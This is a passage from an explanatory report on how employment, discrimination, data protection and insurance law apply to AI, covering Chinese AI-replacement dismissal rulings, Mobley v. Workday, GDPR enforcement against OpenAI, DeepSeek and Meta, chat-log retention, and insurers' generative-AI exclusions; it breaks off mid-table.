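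| Money | Double severance | More than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000) | About 35,000 yuan on top of 41,000 already paid |

In the Beijing case, the arbitrators and courts held that adopting AI was the employer's business decision and that the employer should have foreseen the consequences. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), they considered that the employer had shifted the normal risks of new technology onto the employee.

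The Hangzhou worker, Zhou, refused the lower-paid post and lost his job. The company offered him 311,695 yuan, and he asked for more. The appeal court gave relocations and mergers as typical examples of a major change, according to the Hangzhou municipal government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court also held that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes its finding that the company had not suffered "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The sum in the table comes from eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*.

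A Guangzhou company installed an AI drawing system and abolished a designer's job. The appeal judge, Chen Shiyuan, said that a major change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control. The company still employed designers for complex projects, but it had neither trained the worker for that role nor discussed it with him (许, 2026, *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*).

Whether the employer chose the change cannot be the whole test, because companies usually choose to merge too. None of the three employers had made a serious attempt to keep the worker. A firm that offered retraining and a similar job at similar pay would have a better defence, though the Beijing reasoning suggests it could still lose.

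Taylor Wessing points out that employers in China can still end a contract by agreement, or make collective redundancies because of major technological innovation. The headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, is therefore too broad. Collective redundancies normally require cuts of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce, advance notice to staff and a report to the labour authorities. An employer may therefore find it easier to justify replacing thirty designers than replacing one.

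The three rulings made it more expensive to replace someone with AI, by about $5,000 in Guangzhou, but did not stop any company from using it. They also did not establish whether the replacement worked. This matters most in Hangzhou, where Zhou's job included filtering illegal and privacy-violating content from AI models' answers. Other models took over that check, and the courts had to decide only what the company owed him.

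### Two people on a freight train

Crew-size rules apply regardless of how an employer treats any particular worker. The two-person requirement on Rinehart's list dates from April 2024, when the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adopted it for most freight trains. The second person must be on board no matter how well the software drives, like the monitor the Minneapolis council wanted in robotaxis.

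The safety argument for two-person crews drew on the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when an oil train left unattended by its one-person crew rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A second person can help to secure a train, deal with a breakdown or clear a blocked crossing. But when the FRA first proposed a crew rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019, and an appeals court later threw out that decision. Unions supported the rule throughout, and the railways opposed it.

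The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless freight trains in Western Australia since 2018, on its own private tracks through nearly empty country. This is good evidence that software can drive a heavy train, but it does not show what should happen when a driverless train breaks down across a level crossing in Ohio.

Unlike the ports contract, the American rule has a useful approval process for railways that want to start a new one-person operation. They must submit a risk assessment and, if approved, report every year on the operation's safety. As with Aurora's warning beacons, the regulator learns most from companies that want to depart from the rule, because railways that keep two people aboard supply no evidence of whether the second person helps.

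### Hours limits and driverless trucks

Some labour protections make automation more attractive. A US truck driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and must do so within 14 hours of starting work. The rule is meant to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers, and it does not limit how long software may drive.

A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 60 miles an hour takes nearly 17 hours of driving. A lone driver has to stop for ten hours on the way, but a driverless truck does not, so its cargo arrives at least ten hours sooner and the owner can put the truck on another load. The rest requirement makes little difference on a 200-mile trip. Companies therefore have a strong reason to begin on long motorway routes, which are also easier for the software than city streets. Two people sharing the driving can keep a truck moving for longer, but the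 owner then pays two wages.

Automated trucks lose most of the advantage they gain from the federal hours rule when the law also requires a driver on board. California lifted its ban on testing heavy automated trucks in April 2026 and gave its first permits to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*). The state still requires a safety driver behind the wheel, and that driver's hours are limited.

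The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, sued in August to overturn California's rules on driverless trucks. It argues that the Department of Motor Vehicles failed to study and publish the trucks' economic impact and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. If the first argument succeeds, the state might have to publish an estimate of how the trucks would affect jobs, which crew-size rules do not require.

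Exempting software from limits on driving hours is reasonable because software does not get tired, although the people who monitor driverless trucks remotely still can. The exemption also means regulators lose some information. Most long-haul drivers must use an electronic device that records their driving time, and inspectors can check it at the roadside to see whether a company is pushing its drivers too hard. A similar record for a driverless truck would have to cover other things, such as how often the software requested help and whether anyone was available to respond.

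### Does job protection slow automation?

In economic theory, strict dismissal law can either speed up or slow automation. If workers are expensive to dismiss, a firm may prefer to buy a machine instead of hiring them. But a firm that already has workers saves less from a machine if it must pay to dismiss them, or cannot dismiss them at all.

Evidence on whether stronger labour protections lead firms to use more robots is mixed. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaccaria (2023), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared industries in 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found that stricter protection against dismissal was associated with less investment in industrial robots. Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, found that labour-friendly institutions were associated with more robots, especially in industries where firms invest heavily in equipment they cannot easily resell.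 He argues that strong unions can demand a larger share of the returns once the money is spent, and that robots reduce their bargaining power.

The two papers may not contradict each other, because Presidente looks at labour-friendly institutions in general, while Traverso and colleagues focus on dismissal law. If a union can stop work at an expensive plant, the owner has a reason to want robots, whereas high firing costs make robots less profitable. Both papers report correlations across countries that differ in many other ways, so neither establishes that changing a law would change investment.

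Older work by the economists Gilbert Cette, Jimmy Lopez and Jacques Mairesse suggests that the effect of employment protection depends on the type of technology. They found that stricter protection was associated with more ordinary machinery per worker, no clear change in computing equipment and, on weaker evidence, less research and development. AI software is probably closer to computing equipment than to a robot arm, since a firm can rent it by the month and cancel. That would weaken Presidente's mechanism, which depends on sunk costs. Firing costs would still apply, and the Chinese cases show that they can fall on a firm that has already switched to AI.

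### Discrimination law and hiring software

Employment law also protects job applicants. In the United States, an employer can be liable for disparate impact if its selection method disproportionately screens out a protected group, even unintentionally, unless it can justify the method. Under a rule of thumb for race and sex in federal guidelines from 1978, officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a test passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is two-thirds, which is below the threshold, so the employer may need to justify the test.

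The leading case on AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He sued Workday, not the employers. In May 2025 a federal court in California let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, according to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) by Wiggins Childs, the plaintiffs' lawyers.

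Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case against Workday to proceed. In March, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court may have to settle the question. In June, she allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs in other states, because they allege that Workday builds and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

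In the June ruling, the court also accepted that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court did not treat the company as merely a passive supplier of software. Direct liability for vendors makes an old law much more useful for overseeing AI. Thousands of employers may use the same program, each with too few applicants to reveal a pattern, but a claim against the vendor can cover applicants to all of them.

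Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools focus on human decision-making and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The lack of such training would matter a great deal if the plaintiffs had to prove intent, but a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. Software that marks down applicants for gaps in employment may reject people who have had cancer more often, even if it has no information about their health. One of the plaintiffs alleges something close to this.

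In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Kelley and Rogers argue that existing law already covers workplace AI tools. They are especially critical of New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which requires bias audits. The city agency that enforces it cannot open investigations itself and had reported no complaints as of 2024. Kelley works for a firm that represents employers, and Rogers runs a division of the US Labor Department.

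Discrimination law applies to software, as *Mobley* has so far confirmed, but it also needs someone to enforce it. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the plaintiff early in the case. It cited its own guidance on AI, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That leaves much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

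The case has made testing more attractive to employers' lawyers, and perhaps to employers. Duane Morris tells employers to find out what data a screening system uses and how it ranks people, audit the results regularly, and negotiate audit rights with vendors. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* recommends auditing vendors and keeping records of bias tests. Neither firm measures how many employers have followed this advice. California has gone further by regulation. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

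Discrimination law therefore produces more information about how an AI system behaves than the ports contract or the Chinese dismissal rules do, although it concerns fairness, not physical safety. The public may not see much of this information. In June 2026 Law360 reported that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data from disclosure to the plaintiffs. A company that tests its software through its lawyers can thus learn of a problem without revealing the result. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, such as who applied and who was rejected, so the plaintiffs' experts can still try to calculate the rejection rates.

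## Data protection law

Hiring software, chatbots and credit scores use information about people. In the European Union, companies that handle such information must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR never mentions AI, but it covers any information about an identifiable person, including public posts, so it applies to much of the text that developers scrape from the web to train language models.

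National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to stop processing data, which may force an online service to leave the country.

### Legal grounds, limits and assessments

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data, including consent, the performance of a contract and the company's "legitimate interest". Consent is impractical for scraped text because the developer has no contact with the people who wrote it or appear in it, so developers rely mostly on legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful and real, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Those people also have a right to object. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB),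 which brings the national authorities together, accepted that AI developers can use this ground but left those authorities to assess each case. Data on health, religion, politics and other sensitive matters, which are common in scraped text, need a further justification.

A company with a legal ground for using personal data may still use it only for the purpose it was collected for, or a compatible one. The company may not collect more data than it needs for that purpose or keep the data longer than necessary. A clinic that recorded phone calls to book appointments could not simply pass the recordings to a developer as training material. These limits are much easier to apply to a customer database than to a general-purpose model, because a developer cannot list everything people will do with the model, and training on more data usually improves it.

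If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the company must first write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the precautions against them. This is the closest the GDPR comes to system oversight. But the company assesses its own processing, does not have to publish the assessment, and must consult the authority only if a high risk remains despite its precautions.

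### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of about 1 percent of the subscribers active at the time. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It gave four grounds:

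- OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data.
- It had no legal ground for collecting data on a massive scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave false information about real people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's own terms.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the block. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, which also addressed non-users, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. People could ask OpenAI to delete false information about them but could not have it corrected, which the company said was technically impossible. The order therefore changed how OpenAI dealt with the public but had little effect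 on the model, which had already been trained on the disputed data.

The Garante kept investigating and announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users, and it ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the campaign order, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), written by OpenAI's lawyers.

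The court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains, and did not find that the company had complied with the GDPR. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, but if the company has no such establishment, each national authority can act for itself. OpenAI had none in 2023, but its Irish company took over responsibility for European users in February 2024, while the Italian investigation was still open. A regulator can thus lose a case after years of work because the company has since opened an office elsewhere.

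Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That summary omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. In OpenAI's case, the four-week interruption achieved more than the fine.

### DeepSeek and Meta

The Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The regulator had asked what data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. But the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and on January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian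 app stores. DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so Italy did not have to defer to another EU country's regulator.

The order applied to DeepSeek's service but not its model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a firm in Milan could run R1 on its own servers without sending any data to China. That is good for privacy, but it would not address concerns about what people might do with the model.

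Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads its cases. In 2024 Meta told European users that from June 26 it would use adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram to train AI, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. The Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and the company paused the plan on June 14. It also held back its AI assistant, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

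Meta launched its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025 without having trained it on European users' posts, and began that training on May 27. By then the Irish regulator had persuaded Meta to write clearer notices, give people more time to object, make the objection form easier to use and do more to remove identifying details. Meta left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused after a preliminary review, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

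European users got almost a year's delay and a better way to opt out. But they still had to opt out themselves, so Meta could use the posts of anyone who missed the notice. It is very hard to remove a post's influence from a model after training.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

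In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a narrow reading of the law that would have let a firm avoid all this by having an employee make the final decision. The case was against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight it gave to each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

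The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

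The ruling depends heavily on what lenders do with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for employers could be making automated decisions if the employers almost never interview low-ranked applicants. The rules on automated decisions would then apply to the software vendor, as American discrimination law may under *Mobley v. Workday*.

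Firms that want to stay outside Article 22 can treat the score as one factor among several, give reviewers the time and authority to depart from it, and record how often they do. After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. It is cheaper to have someone approve the machine's answer, but that may not work. Uber told a Dutch court that staff reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, and applied Article 22. (Whether a reviewer with real authority actually checks anything is harder to establish.)

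### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR part is still a proposal. The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In October the camps were still far apart, according to Stroebele Romero (2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Council and Parliament must then agree on a common text.

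Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out the Council's main changes. These are the ones that matter most for AI:

| | GDPR today | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running AI | Companies often rely on legitimate interest, but lawyers dispute it | A new Article 88bis names legitimate interest as a possible ground |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Needs one of the GDPR's listed exceptions | Allowed if incidental; companies must delete what they find or, if they cannot, keep it out of the system's outputs |
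| Data with names replaced by codes | Status depends on case law | Not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people |
| Reporting a data breach | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |

noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, argues that the AI clause would automatically put companies' interests above people's privacy. That goes too far, since Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. But noyb is right that both safeguards already exist, so the clause mostly settles a legal doubt in the companies' favour. The group also lists Germany among the supporters, despite its vote against the package. Germany's main complaints were about trade secrets and the lack of an impact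 study, so it may well have supported the AI clause.

The Council had opposed this clause in April, when a draft explicitly rejected writing AI training into the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, critics who wanted a bolder reform complained that the Council had moved most of the Commission's changes into explanatory passages and future EDPB guidance (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)). By October the clause was back in the binding text.

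The Commission also wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of when companies may make them. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor asked lawmakers to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right, but its explanatory text added that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A human can assess almost any loan application, so this would make the contract exception considerably easier to use. SCHUFA's scores could still count as automated decisions, but lenders would have less trouble justifying them.

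The change to breach reporting may matter more for oversight than it appears. After the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, OpenAI might have argued that exposing conversation titles and partial payment details did not put people at high risk. Under the Council's rule, it could then have chosen not to report the incident to the authorities, though they could still have learned of it from the press.

### Why safety work needs logs

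Much of the safety work on a deployed AI system depends on records of what people asked and how it answered. Someone planning a cyberattack may spread the work over dozens of harmless-looking requests, which a company can connect only if it still has the earlier ones. Auditors checking a hiring tool for racial bias need to know the applicants' race, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. Accident investigators need logs from before the accident, when no one had a reason to keep them.

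The GDPR's limits on retention, reuse and sensitive data make it harder to keep logs from AI systems and audit them for bias. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. Lawmakers have been more willing to accommodate bias audits. When the Commission proposed wider use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked it to limit this to what is strictly necessary, National Law Review reported.

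How long a company keeps chats can also depend on choices that have little to do with safety. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train its models on their chats. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for only 30 days if they refused, and that the longer period would also help it detect misuse. Someone planning to misuse the system therefore has a reason to refuse. Anthropic keeps chats longer if its systems flag them as breaking its rules, but this helps only if the systems flag them before they are deleted.

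The best-known dispute over keeping AI logs arose from the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, and it wanted users' conversations as evidence. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The newspaper argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

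On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and many developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and conflicted with European privacy law. The order did conflict with that law, though OpenAI had some room to comply with both because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim. But an American court order does not in itself create a legal obligation under the GDPR, and it is hard to argue that a copyright case needed the deleted chats of millions of people who had never asked about a newspaper. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended on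 September 26, after the parties reached an agreement. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million older conversations with identifying details removed.

An investigator looking into a chatbot's part in a crime or suicide could face the same difficulty as the newspaper, because the chats may be deleted before anyone asks for them. The case shows that a court can stop deletion once there is a specific reason, but cannot recover chats the company has already erased.

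Privacy advocates can instead cite the same dispute to show the risks of keeping logs for safety. A newspaper's lawsuit kept conversations in storage after users had deleted them, including some about an illness or a divorce. Litigants, police forces and employers could make the same demands for safety logs, and the logs could also leak, as ChatGPT's users found in 2023.

The privacy side also argues that the GDPR leaves enough room for safety work. Its preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a company that logs for these reasons mainly has to justify what it keeps and set a time limit. It can delete ordinary chats quickly, keep flagged ones for longer, and preserve the rest if it discovers an incident. It can also study use in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio system, published in December 2024, summarises conversations without personal details and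 groups them by topic, so analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats.

This answers much of the objection, but it works less well for misuse that nobody has recognised yet. A company's filters will not flag such misuse, and investigators will later want to search the ordinary chats the company has deleted. How long those chats are worth keeping depends largely on how long companies tend to take to discover new kinds of misuse. A company that published that delay would have a much better case for longer retention than one that appealed to safety in general.

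### Later launches, regional storage and zero retention

Europeans have often received AI products later than Americans. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not in the EU. It planned a European launch for June, postponed it after the Irish regulator said it had not seen an impact assessment, and released Bard there in July. OpenAI also left the EU, Switzerland and Britain out of the launch of ChatGPT Health.

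Organisations sometimes withhold or abandon AI products for reasons other than data protection law. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, when it held back its AI features in 2024. *To Build or Not to Build* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists data protection rules among dozens of reasons why organisations abandon AI projects, including cost, poor performance and customers who did not want the product. Economists have tried to measure the GDPR's effect on investment and on products leaving the market, mostly using data from before generative AI.

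The GDPR restricts data transfers to countries without comparable protection, though it does not require companies to store data in Europe. Years of litigation over transfers to the United States have made many European customers cautious, and since February 2025 OpenAI has let some business customers keep their data in Europe. French health law is stricter. Anyone who hosts patient data for others must hold a special certificate, and certificate holders must now store the data within the European Economic Area. Customers can get the same model wherever their data is stored, so these rules mostly affect where companies put their servers.

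Customers who handle health data often want the AI company to store nothing. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may share patient records with an AI company only under a contract that requires the company to protect them. OpenAI's contracts of this kind with developers cover only services that can run without retaining the questions or answers. This helps keep patient data out of leaks and lawsuits, and the order in the New York Times case did not apply to such accounts.

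Zero retention also prevents OpenAI from reviewing those conversations later. Its automated filters can still check each request as it arrives. But if the model repeatedly missed the same dangerous drug interaction, OpenAI would have no records to reveal the pattern. A hospital might keep its own records, but they would cover only its patients.

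## Insurance rules and insurers' own conditions

Insurance affects AI in three ways. Governments can require a company to have cover before it starts an activity, as they do for driving. Insurers can refuse to cover AI or set conditions for covering it. And because insurance is a regulated trade, the law can restrict how insurers use AI on their own customers.

An insurer that refuses coverage can stop a small company almost as effectively as a law can, because landlords, lenders and large customers often want proof of insurance before they sign a contract.

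### Cover for driverless cars

To test automated vehicles in California, a manufacturer must prove that it could pay $5 million in damages for deaths, injuries and damaged property. The California DMV's testing rules accept an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's guarantee to pay) or a certificate of self-insurance. The sum comes from a state statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*. The rule for commercial service, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, accepts the same kinds of proof and leaves the amount to the statute.

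California requires $5 million of cover from a manufacturer testing autonomous cars, while an ordinary motorist there needs only $60,000 for injuries in one accident. But the $5 million is a total for the manufacturer, so a company testing 1,000 cars needs no more than one testing five. It is also less than one bad crash can cost. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the woman its robotaxi dragged in San Francisco at between $8 million and $12 million.

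A company rich enough to pay its own claims can self-insure, so it does not have to convince an insurer that its software drives well. The insurance requirement mainly ensures that victims can collect, and California assesses the software's safety separately. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, most companies must log at least 50,000 test miles before they can deploy, while operators of heavy trucks must log 500,000 with a driver and another 500,000 without. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

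Britain has addressed a gap in ordinary motor insurance, which pays when a driver is at fault. If the car was driving itself, the person in the front seat may have done nothing wrong. The victim would then have to sue the manufacturer and might be unable to prove what had failed, as in Dickinson's example of the car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with this by making the insurer pay first. Under its part on *Automated vehicles*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself and someone suffers damage, "the insurer is liable for that damage". The victim, who may be the person in the driver's seat, must show that the car caused the accident but not that anyone was careless. The insurer can recover the money from the maker of the vehicle or its software, according to Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles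 Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018). If the car was uninsured, its owner pays, according to Herbert Smith Freehills.

Insurers may not use policy terms to avoid this liability, with a narrow exception for an insured person who tampered with the software or ignored a safety-critical update. Even then, a pedestrian hit by the car would still be paid.

The rule gives insurers a reason to find out why automated cars crash, because an insurer that traces a crash to faulty software can claim the cost back from the manufacturer. The insurer faces the same technical problem as the victim would have, but it can hire engineers and compare many similar crashes. It will also need data that the manufacturer usually holds. There is little experience with this so far, since the full regime for automated vehicles is not due until late 2027 (Jones Day, 2026).

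### The generative AI exclusions

Most companies that use AI have no special insurance for it. They have a commercial general liability policy, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they probably covered much of the harm it caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers realised ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had not accounted for in their premiums.

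The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most US insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional clauses that exclude generative AI:

| Form | What it removes from the policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
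| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The Insurance Services Office uses the same definition in CG 35 08.

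The word "responses" may cover systems that few engineers would call generative. Lyons illustrates the danger of AI with a badly calibrated vision system that passes a run of defective goods before anyone notices. That system sorts images and creates no content, but a court could decide that its "pass" is a response.

"Arising out of" is just as vague about how much AI use it takes to lose cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, says the exclusion could apply to a builder who used AI only for a single estimate, if that estimate contributed to a later claim. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favour. No leading case had settled the matter by July 2026, according to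 Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

### Broader exclusions, and how many policies have them

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with what it called an "absolute" exclusion, for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension plans. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association in London, includes the text of an absolute exclusion. That text opens with the same words that Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes from Berkley.

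The clause excludes claims over any use of AI "by any person or entity", including promises made by a chatbot and a company's failure to spot AI content made by others. An accountancy firm that sent a client's money to a fraudster using a cloned voice could lose its cover for the client's claim even if the firm had not used AI. The clause also excludes claims over inadequate AI policies or training, and over official demands that a company assess the risks of AI. A company that tests its AI systems thoroughly loses the same cover as one that never tests them.

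In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably become more likely, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. AIG also told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. By April 2026 Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had joined AIG and Berkley in filing the ISO forms or their own versions.

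Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. A filing lets an insurer attach a clause to its policies but does not show how often it has done so. An insurer that filed one clause for three products in 49 states could account for 147 records. Rosanes (2026) cites the same count in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but a count of filings does not support that headline. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO clauses, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

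Lam defends the clauses by arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. This is a fair point, since a bakery with a chatbot still needs cover for customers who slip on the floor. Competition may also limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt them quickly but thinks some will prefer to charge extra for AI, because a policy that excludes something every business uses is hard to sell. The consumer group United Policyholders says insurers have done this before, responding to Covid-19 and cryptocurrency with broad exclusions that they later refined.

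Some British insurers now explicitly cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after Beazley took a similar step (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

### A thousand policies and one model

Insurers have a stronger reason to worry about AI than its novelty. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI, and each policy has a 0.1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $1 million a year, whether the losses happen separately or together.

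If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. The chance of more than five is about 1 in 1,700, so a reserve of $5 million will nearly always be enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault would trigger every loss at once, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other.

| | Independent faults | Ten models with 100 policies each | One model for all |
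|---|---|---|---|
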